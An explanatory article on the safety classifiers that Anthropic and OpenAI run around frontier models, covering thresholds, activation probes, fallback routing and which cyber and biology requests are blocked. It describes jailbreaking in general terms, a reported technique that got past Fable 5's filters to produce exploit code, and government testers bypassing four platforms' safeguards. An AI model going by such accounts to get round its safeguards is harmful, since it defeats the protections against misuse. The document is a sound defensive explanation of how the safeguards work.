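# Safety filters on frontier AI models: what they block, what developers can see, and how they affect benchmark scores

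## What are these filters, and where do they sit?

Safety filters are automated systems that inspect what people send to an AI model and what it writes back, and can stop the exchange. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run these filters in front of their most capable models to prevent uses such as cyberattacks. The filters also catch harmless requests. When that happens, a program may get no answer or an answer from a different model, which matters to anyone who builds software on these models or compares their test scores.

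Engineers call these filters classifiers, a general term for programs that sort things into categories. An email spam filter, for example, is a classifier that sorts messages into the inbox or the junk folder. A safety classifier similarly sorts requests and answers. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 describes the company's classifiers as AI systems, separate from the main model, that detect possible misuse and prevent the main model from responding. Like spam filters, safety classifiers sometimes flag something harmless, which is called a false positive. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after Fable 5 came out, the question "What is protein?" was enough to move a conversation to a weaker model. Within days the same question got a normal answer.

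### From the developer's program to the model and back

Suppose a developer asks a coding tool to "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that OpenAI discusses in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The model runs on the provider's servers, and the tool reaches it through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format that one program uses to send requests to another. The coding tool is a harness, the software around a model that sends requests, runs tools and handles the answers. It sends the developer's sentence along with standing instructions and the contents of some files. Harnesses differ in how much they help the model. Anthropic says that earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even when a harness gave them extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished it using a harness that supplied only screenshots.

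The first check happens before the model writes anything. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, run on every request and review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A developer can therefore trigger a filter with text someone else wrote, perhaps an old code comment that describes an attack.

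If the request passes, the model starts to answer, and the API can stream the answer, sending it in pieces as the model produces it. Classifiers keep checking during this stage. If one is triggered partway through, the developer receives the beginning of an answer and a refusal notice, as Anthropic explains in *Handle streaming refusals*.

If no filter is triggered, the harness receives the whole answer. A coding task usually requires further requests. The answer may call for a test, in which case the harness runs it and sends the result back with the rest of the conversation, and the checks begin again. Small error rates therefore add up over a long task. For example, if a classifier had a hypothetical error rate of one false flag per thousand harmless requests, independently each time, a task of 500 requests would have about a 39% chance of at least one false positive. Real flags are not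 independent, because each request repeats most of the previous one, so the risk is probably lower than 39% for most tasks and much higher for tasks close to a forbidden subject.

A blocked request can still get an answer through fallback, which sends it to another, usually less capable, model. A student who asks Fable 5.1 about toxicology in the Claude app may get the reply from Claude Opus 5, with a notice that the model has changed. Anthropic's apps do this by default, while developers using the API have to set it up. A provider can also send a request to another model without the developer having asked for it, which is called rerouting. OpenAI warns in *Cyber Safety*, a documentation page for developers, that requests its systems mistake for suspicious activity may go to an older model, GPT-5.2.

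### Trained refusals, classifiers and action against accounts

Besides being blocked by a classifier, a request may be refused by the model itself, because its developer trained it to do so. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials. On Anthropic's API, a model refusal reaches the harness as ordinary text in place of code, whereas a classifier refusal carries a label that software can read. A program can therefore count classifier refusals easily, but it has to interpret the answer to detect a model refusal.

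Action against an account works on a longer timescale. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), in early 2026 OpenAI could respond to repeated flags by sending all of a user's requests to the weaker model until the user resolved the flags through a verification programme or the measure lapsed. Even a request to rename a variable would then go to the weaker model, although no classifier had flagged it. OpenAI's later developer documentation says the company may go further and temporarily withdraw access to the models when suspicious traffic exceeds certain thresholds, in which case requests return an error.

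Some monitoring only flags conversations for later review, without interrupting them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude write a short assessment of a conversation after answering, hidden from users. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* gives the company's figures for Fable 5. The assessments caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because these percentages are measured against another classifier, they don't count harmful conversations that both systems missed.

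### Why providers add classifiers to training

One reason to add filters to a model already trained to refuse harmful requests is that trained refusals fail at a noticeable rate once the model does more than chat. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model of its current family, without the real-time filters that protect it in production. With instructions close to the chat app's standing ones, the model responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful questions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it refused only 84.3% of malicious requests, such as those for malware. It let through roughly one in six, compared with one in three for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5.

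Those figures cover only requests that testers chose in advance. Determined users also look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging requests to get past a model's safeguards, such as asking for bomb-making instructions as dialogue for a novel. With a separate classifier, a jailbreak has to work on both the model and a system with different training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI argues for layers of protection because if one fails, others may still prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. The post is as much about misbehaviour by OpenAI's own models as about misuse.

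Most of the evidence on how well this works on Fable 5 comes from Anthropic. The company says an unnamed outside partner found that the filtered model did not comply with any harmful single-message request about cyberattacks, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. More than 1,000 hours of work in an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole range of forbidden requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that they can be detected before anyone uses them at scale.

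Classifiers are also easier to change than the model behind them. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's filters, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block that technique. Anthropic says it does so in over 99% of cases (*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Infosecurity Magazine). A provider can also switch a classifier off for one customer and leave it on for everyone else.

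That last property matters because many requests are dual use, meaning the same question can help a defender or an attacker. "Find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a maintainer who wants to patch the program, or from someone who has copied the code and wants to break into the systems that run it. Biology has the same problem. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

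A classifier sees only the text, so it can't distinguish between two people who send the same request. The provider can block both, answer both, or find out who is asking. Anthropic and OpenAI combine broad filters for the public with trusted access programmes, which relax some filters for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. At launch, Anthropic said the broad filters triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That is an average over all users, including those who never ask about biology or security, and the figure for a virologist would be far higher. It also counts correct blocks together with false positives.

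### One model under two names

Two Anthropic products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, show how much now depends on the filters. Anthropic launched both on the same day, but it opened Fable 5 to the public and at first limited Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, describes them as two configurations of one new large language model (Anthropic, 2026). They share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds to any input, but differ in their safeguards.

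Mythos 5 is therefore no smarter than Fable 5. Anthropic says the two perform effectively the same in sessions where no filter fires, which made up more than 95% of sessions in its early data. Mythos 5 can also still have some filters on. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for its security partners, and planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

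The arrangement explains why Fable 5's filters were so strict. A user who gets past them reaches the hacking skills that Anthropic had decided in April not to offer the public, whereas the model behind an ordinary product's classifier has only abilities the company was willing to release anyway. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 because this weaker model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones.

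Anthropic also runs classifiers against distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. A company might send Claude a hundred thousand programming questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic worries that the copy could have much of Fable 5's skill and none of its filters.

### How the filters spread

Filters of this kind began as a narrow measure and reached most of Anthropic's current models in about eighteen months.

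- **2025.** With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's API begins to report a refusal as a distinct outcome when a classifier stops a streamed answer.
- **5 February 2026.** OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex with classifiers that watch for suspicious cyber activity and reroute flagged requests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, calls it the company's first model to reach "high" on OpenAI's internal scale of cyber risk. OpenAI has no definitive evidence that the model can fully automate an attack and describes the measures as a precaution, Fortune (2026) reports.
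- **April 2026.** Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and says that a general release must wait for stronger safeguards.
- **9 June 2026.** Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appear. Anthropic also announces, and a day later withdraws, a safeguard that would have weakened some answers without telling the user.
- **July 2026.** Fable 5 returns after a suspension, with the new classifier. Claude Opus 5 follows with lighter filters: some requests fall back to another model, but general questions about biology and chemistry do not, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.
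- **September and October 2026.** Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ship with cyber safeguards that vetted users can have relaxed. Haiku 5.5 follows on 7 October, the first model in Anthropic's cheapest line with built-in safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, as CNA reports in *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*.
- **Late October 2026.** Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon and limits it at first to a subset of cyber defenders.
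- **9 November 2026.** Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again one underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Within the Claude 5.5 family, more capable models generally have stricter filters. With safeguards off, Opus 5.5 solved 67.6% of a set of multi-stage cyber operations and Sonnet 5.5 solved 46.1%, while an early version of Haiku 5.5 managed only 3.3%. So Haiku's filters allow more defensive work than Sonnet's, though they still block penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

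Anthropic most recently loosened the filters with Fable 5.2, recording about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says protection is as strong as before. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were false positives, but the number of blocks alone can't confirm that.

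It is harder to tell which of these layers Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, use. Google says that Gemini 4 Carbon combines safety training with "real-time misuse defenses" and monitoring of the model's reasoning, as Help Net Security reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). The phrase suggests classifiers but does not confirm them. The evidence on Grok comes from covert tests that the US Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, ran on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the tests triggered safeguards on all four, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, and that investigators got past each platform's protections in under 12 hours. The detailed findings do not name the platforms, so they do not show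 which layers SpaceXAI uses. The office agreed that it had run too few trials to compare the companies, and the tests predate the Claude 5.5 models and Fable 5.2.

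## How does a classifier decide to stop a request?

A safety classifier turns text into a score for how likely that text is to be harmful. If the score passes a fixed limit, called the threshold, the system stops the exchange. Anthropic's researchers describe how they build such classifiers in two papers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that uses much less compute. Both papers deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The same method can cover other subjects, but the papers' figures don't describe Anthropic's filters against hacking or distillation.

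### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic starts with a plain-English document, which it calls a constitution, listing the kinds of content the classifier should block and the kinds it should allow. For a filter against chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues put subjects such as buying and purifying restricted chemicals on the forbidden list. The allowed list included school chemistry, common medications and the chemistry of baking. It also included some clearly harmful subjects, such as counterfeiting money and phishing, because the researchers wanted this classifier to catch only content about chemical weapons.

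The researchers then turned the rules into examples with a language model that lacked the usual training to refuse. The model wrote requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers removed examples in which the model had refused anyway. To add variety, they translated and reworded the rest and disguised some as an attacker might. They also mixed in ordinary harmless conversations that they collected from contractors rather than from Claude's users.

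The classifier that learns from these examples is itself a language model. In the 2025 paper's main cost test, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To judge a request, the classifier receives a description of its task, the conversation, and the unfinished sentence "The dialog was". Its score is the probability it assigns to "harmful" as the continuation. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the errors between these predictions and the correct labels.

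When Sharma and colleagues added harmless examples from the allowed list to the training data, the classifiers' robustness, meaning their ability to catch attacks, improved by more than 40%. Without such examples, a classifier trained only on weapons questions and general conversation could learn to flag all chemistry. Its makers would then have to raise the threshold to avoid blocking chemistry students, and more real attacks would get through.

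Written rules also make the system easier to revise, because staff can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain. Anthropic did this when it retuned Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

### Where to set the threshold

A trained classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while staying within set limits on false positives. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-message conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of mostly harmless questions that sound harmful.

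Limits like these need to be strict because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 500. About 84% of the roughly 595 flags are therefore false.

The classifier in this example flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. Because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, only 16% of flagged requests are harmful. A single flag is therefore weak evidence that a user meant harm.

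Moving the threshold changes the rates of both kinds of error. The table below extends the invented example to a lower (stricter) threshold and a higher (more lenient) one.

| Threshold (invented figures) | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | about 5,000 | 98% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | about 500 | 84% |
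| High | 80 | 20 | about 100 | 56% |

The low threshold catches four more harmful requests than the middle one, but it also interrupts about 4,500 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one missed request could do, so a provider might use the low threshold for biological weapons but not for spam.

Anthropic has sometimes chosen strict filters. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to outside testers would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, making it unusable as a product. Fable 5 launched with what Anthropic calls a safety margin, meaning that its filter blocked some biology requests that were very likely harmless.

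Changing the threshold can reduce either missed attacks or false positives, but only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the provider needs a better classifier. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and those trained on more data generally caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

### Checking the question, the answer and both together

The 2025 system used an input classifier, which checked the request before the model answered, and an output classifier, which checked only the answer. The second check is useful because an innocent-looking request can still lead to a dangerous answer.

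The output classifier produces a new score after every token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one), so that users don't have to wait for the complete answer before they can start reading. Each score estimates, from the text so far, whether the complete answer will be harmful. A block can therefore arrive in the middle of an answer. If the score passes the threshold at token 200, the user has already received most or all of the first 199 tokens.

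When a classifier stops an answer partway, harmful text may already have come out. Sharma and colleagues checked this with 10,000 answers to attack prompts. For each answer the output classifier had blocked, they used a language model to judge whether the text up to the point where the score first passed the threshold was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. The surrounding software also has to act promptly. During the researchers' tests with outsiders, a programming error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

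When a classifier checks every token, one high score ends the answer, and nothing the model would have written afterwards can reverse the decision. The classifier is therefore more likely to stop a harmless answer by mistake if the answer is long.

Another weakness of judging an answer by itself is that its meaning can depend on the request. "Double the amount and leave it for an hour" could be advice about bread dough or about something dangerous. The 2026 paper therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which first checks the request alone, then checks the growing answer together with the request, one batch of tokens at a time. This increased the computation needed for the safeguards by about 50%, because a model the size of Haiku now had to process the answers instead of a smaller one.

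The filter also reads files, search results and memory for context. A language model receives all of this as input, and any of it can change what a request means. "Finish the script in the attached file" is harmless or dangerous depending on the file. A filter that checked only the typed sentence would miss a harmful request placed in a document. The 2025 input classifier's instructions therefore covered both the user's messages and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions an app's developer gives the model.

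Typed messages are probably a small part of what the model reads. In a random sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found that the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. Few people type thousands of words into a chat box, so most of that input was presumably earlier conversation, documents and standing instructions. Checking all of this input can frustrate users in long conversations, because a passage that triggered the filter remains part of the input. Anthropic warns that on Fable 5, such a passage may trigger the filter again when the user returns to that model.

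### A cheap check first, a stronger one when needed

Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, and almost all exchanges are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the work into two stages. The first stage uses little compute and checks every exchange, and a stronger classifier checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

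The cost is easy to work out:

total cost = cost of the first stage + (share of traffic passed on × cost of the second stage)

In the researchers' first attempt, the first stage was a separate classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the two stages together average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, so any large further reduction had to come from the first stage.

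The solution was to reuse work that the main model does anyway. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each token, called activations, which carry information about the text so far. Normally the system uses them to produce the next token and then discards them. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input. It multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results:

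score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are activations, the w's are weights learned in training, and b is a constant. A standard formula then converts the sum into a probability.

The probe needs far less compute than a separate language model. In the paper's example, which uses Google's Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that such probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model.

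When a probe scores every token, one alarming word can easily push the score too high. The 2026 version averages scores over neighbouring tokens, with a window of 16 during training, so the averaged score rises only when high scores persist across several tokens.

The researchers also had to train the probe with labels that apply to a whole exchange rather than to each token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless question about fermentation, and the user goes on to ask about a weapon in only one of them. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score on the shared opening, because it is labelled "harmful" in one conversation and "harmless" in the other. The researchers avoided this by giving the highest-scoring tokens most of the weight in training. The probe can then give the opening a low score in both conversations and raise the score when the weapon appears.

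In the finished system, which the researchers built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes the first threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score exceeds a second threshold, the system stops the exchange. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. More than 99% of the exchanges that got a second check would therefore continue, perhaps after a short delay.

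These figures also account for most of the compute saving. The first stage uses almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic goes to the second, so the formula above gives about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier 0.43. The paper also reports an eightfold reduction.

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. But the two stages aren't fully independent, as Cunningham and colleagues noted in their 2025 study, because the stronger classifier never sees what the first stage lets through and so can't catch what it misses. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get around the finished 2026 system and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Outside experts had found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version.

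### Computing costs and false positives

Sharma and colleagues estimated that their 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on Anthropic's prices for processing text and the sample of 1,000 exchanges. They also ran the classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai to measure unnecessary refusals. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, so this estimate is fairly rough.

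For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues used a shadow deployment, in which a filter runs on real traffic without affecting the answers. It lasted from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Their paper compares the result with three other designs, including their own version of the old pair of classifiers:

| Design | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
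| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The largest improvement is in added computing, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The table shows that refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the old design to 0.05%. This is a fairer comparison than the 87% drop reported in the same post, which compares the new 0.05% with 0.38% from 2025, because those two figures come from different classifiers, thresholds and samples of users. The final system also refused slightly more requests than the two designs before it. Even the differences in the table call for some caution, because the designs did not all protect the same Claude model.

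Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries, so it includes correct blocks. The difference is small if harmful requests are as rare as in the invented example, where the classifier flags 595 requests in a million, or about 0.06% of all requests and 0.05% of the harmless ones.

Like the launch figure for Fable 5, these averages understate the rates for people who ask about science. Sharma and colleagues also tested their 2025 classifiers on harmless chemistry questions from two benchmarks. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26.05% on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Of 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The researchers attribute the high GPQA rate to the classifier's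 limited understanding of difficult chemistry, and larger classifiers generally did better. The newer design may not have solved the problem, since the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Users of Fable 5 can't rely on the 0.05% figure either, because that model's filters cover more subjects and Anthropic deliberately launched it with almost all biology questions blocked.

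### What is known about OpenAI's classifiers

OpenAI has also used classifiers in stages. For GPT-5, it described a fast first-tier classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. Cunningham and colleagues quote this description and add that a check that requires more compute runs only when necessary. An earlier safeguard, on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, was a "reasoning monitor" that detected prompts about dangerous materials and had the model withhold its advice, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*.

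OpenAI's first tier therefore sorts requests by subject, whereas Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm. A homework question about cell division would go on to OpenAI's second tier, while Anthropic's probe should usually let it pass. The student might never notice, because a question sent to the second tier isn't necessarily refused. The main drawback of a broad first tier is the extra computing it requires.

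With GPT-5, OpenAI also changed how the model itself handles dual-use questions. Its new training method, "safe-completions", focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the user's intentions are acceptable. OpenAI explains that some questions are safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer with enough practical detail. A model trained this way can give the general answer and leave out the detail, whereas a classifier that can only stop an answer or let it continue cannot.

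OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model, released in March 2026, as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high cyber capability, building on those for GPT-5.3-Codex. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added "activation classifiers" to detect cyber abuse. The name suggests that they are similar to Anthropic's probe, but it doesn't show whether they can stop a request themselves or only pass it to another check.

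The 2026 Anthropic paper describes OpenAI's two tiers without giving thresholds, compute requirements or false-positive rates, so it can't show whether OpenAI's filters interrupt more harmless requests than Anthropic's. Anthropic also keeps some things private. Sharma and colleagues left out certain details for security reasons, and the 2026 paper does not include the constitution behind its classifiers.

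## Which cyber and biology requests are blocked, and who can have the block lifted?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber filters mainly block requests to build or carry out an attack, and generally allow ordinary work on secure software. Anthropic has narrowed Fable's biology filter since June 2026. The filter now usually allows health and school questions but still sends professional research to a weaker model. Both companies run trusted access programmes for security professionals and biologists.

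### Which security requests the filters stop

Fable 5.1 can search source code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. If a user asks for an exploit, a program that uses one of those flaws to break in, an Opus model answers instead. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists two other tasks that go to Opus: penetration testing and searching for vulnerabilities in binaries, which are programs in the form a computer runs. Anthropic gives no reason for treating binaries differently from source code. A likely reason is that a program's owner normally has the source code, while an outsider often has only the binary.

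Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a wider cyber filter. In Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*, Anthropic executive Dianne Penn gives the example of a college student who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in a software package. At launch, Opus 4.8 would answer that request instead of Fable 5, but Fable 5.1 now accepts such requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the launch classifiers covered exploits and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. Anthropic tested them in a mode that blocked requests without passing them to Opus. Fable 5 made no progress on the offensive tasks in those tests, but nobody was trying to evade the filters.

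OpenAI also blocks exploit-writing by default. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows two possible responses to a request that GPT-5.5 write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Sometimes the user gets a classifier refusal, with a notice that the chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk. Other times the user gets a model refusal, in which the model declines and offers something safer, such as a tool that checks whether a website runs an affected version.

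The table shows how the two companies have described their filters since February 2026. It omits Google because Google's description of the protections on Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't list any blocked subjects.

| Provider and model | Date | Blocked or sent to another model | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Traffic that looks like suspicious cyber activity | Ordinary coding |
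| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 without trusted access | May 2026 | Exploits for published vulnerabilities | Version checks, attack detection rules, ordinary coding |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 at launch | June 2026 | Exploits and other offensive cyber tasks; most biology and chemistry | Most other subjects |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 after the biology update | August 2026 | Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Lab results, symptoms, biology lessons, more clinical tasks |
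| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Exploits, penetration testing, scans of binaries; life sciences research | Searching source code for vulnerabilities; most elementary biology and medicine |
| Help Net Security on Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Exploits, penetration testing; most biology research | As for Fable 5.1, with fewer blocks |

The cyber filters also stop people who are only reading about attacks. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code blocked its writer's questions about a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) that targeted Claude Code. The newsletter attributes the block to classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, partly to gain experience before a broad release of its strongest models. People who build security software are blocked more often. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool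 Cursor, a team developing security apps complained that Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable because most of their prompts were blocked.

### Which biology requests the filters stop

Fable 5.1 should now answer a patient who asks it to explain a blood test, but the filter will probably send a virologist's question about how a mutation changes a virus to Opus 5. Because the filter diverts a large fraction of dual-use questions in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design, Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development.

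This line is hard to draw by subject because useful medicine often involves dangerous material. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Making a live vaccine also requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. A request for help with either task could look much like one for help with a poison or a biological weapon.

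When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it made little attempt to separate harmful biology questions from harmless ones and blocked almost all of them, including "What is protein?" Its earlier classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it expanded the block because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research outside that set, and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

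### How Anthropic changed Fable's filters

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

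The order followed the report by Amazon researchers on a way around Fable 5's filters. According to the news site DIGIT, their technique got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that other models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the technique gave attackers little new. The reply is weaker on the exploit code, because writing an exploit takes different skills from finding a vulnerability.

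The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the classifier Anthropic had trained against Amazon's technique. Infosecurity Magazine reports an "over 99%" success rate for this classifier, but that figure covers only Amazon's technique, so it doesn't show how well the filters stop other jailbreaks. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports Anthropic's view that the answers in the few cases that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

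RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reported that the new classifier would cause Fable 5 to fall back to Opus 4.8 for some routine coding and debugging. This is plausible because a programmer looking for the cause of a crash reads code in much the same way as someone looking for a security flaw.

In early August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter by rewriting the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. Anthropic notes that the update reached its own apps and API before the cloud companies that resell Claude. For a while, the same biology question could get an answer from Fable in the Claude app and from Opus through Amazon.

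In September, Anthropic relaxed the cyber filter to let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities. Less than three months earlier, the government had restricted Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers got it to search for them. Anthropic still blocks exploit-writing, the more serious part of what the researchers found.

### What the reported reductions measure

Anthropic says the August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. That is a reduction in fallbacks, not a share of all biology questions, most of which may not have been triggering fallbacks before the update. It also doesn't cover Fable 5's cyber and distillation blocks.

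In September, Anthropic used the same number for a narrower claim, that the filter fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) shortened this to 85% fewer interventions for medical or biology questions, which could lead a researcher to expect a similar improvement. But Anthropic kept its block on dual-use research, so a toxicologist may have noticed no change. If research questions still trigger the filter as often as before, they caused at most 15% of the biology fallbacks in the August tests, because the other 85% have disappeared.

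The September announcement also describes the promised cyber change as 60% fewer false positives in one passage and, in another, as about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber filters for Claude Code users. The second description is more useful because part of the reduction came from a new rule permitting vulnerability searches, which lowers the number of blocks even if the classifier is no better at recognising harmless requests.

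The 55% fall in blocks with Fable 5.2 combines a reduction of about 60% for cyber with one of about 40% for biology, according to Help Net Security. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all blocks, the figures imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

This agrees with Anthropic's help page, which as of September 2026 listed biology, distillation and AI development, but not cybersecurity, as the areas with its lowest false-positive rates. Anthropic measured all these figures itself, and they count blocks rather than the harm the blocks prevented.

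### Why Anthropic blocked so much, and who objected

Anthropic's main argument for the wide margin is that wrongly answering a request could help someone make a biological weapon, while a student who is wrongly blocked still gets an answer from Opus. Anthropic says its tests show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. It also expects skilled attackers to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, so a filter that blocks only obviously harmful questions would miss the people it is most important to stop.

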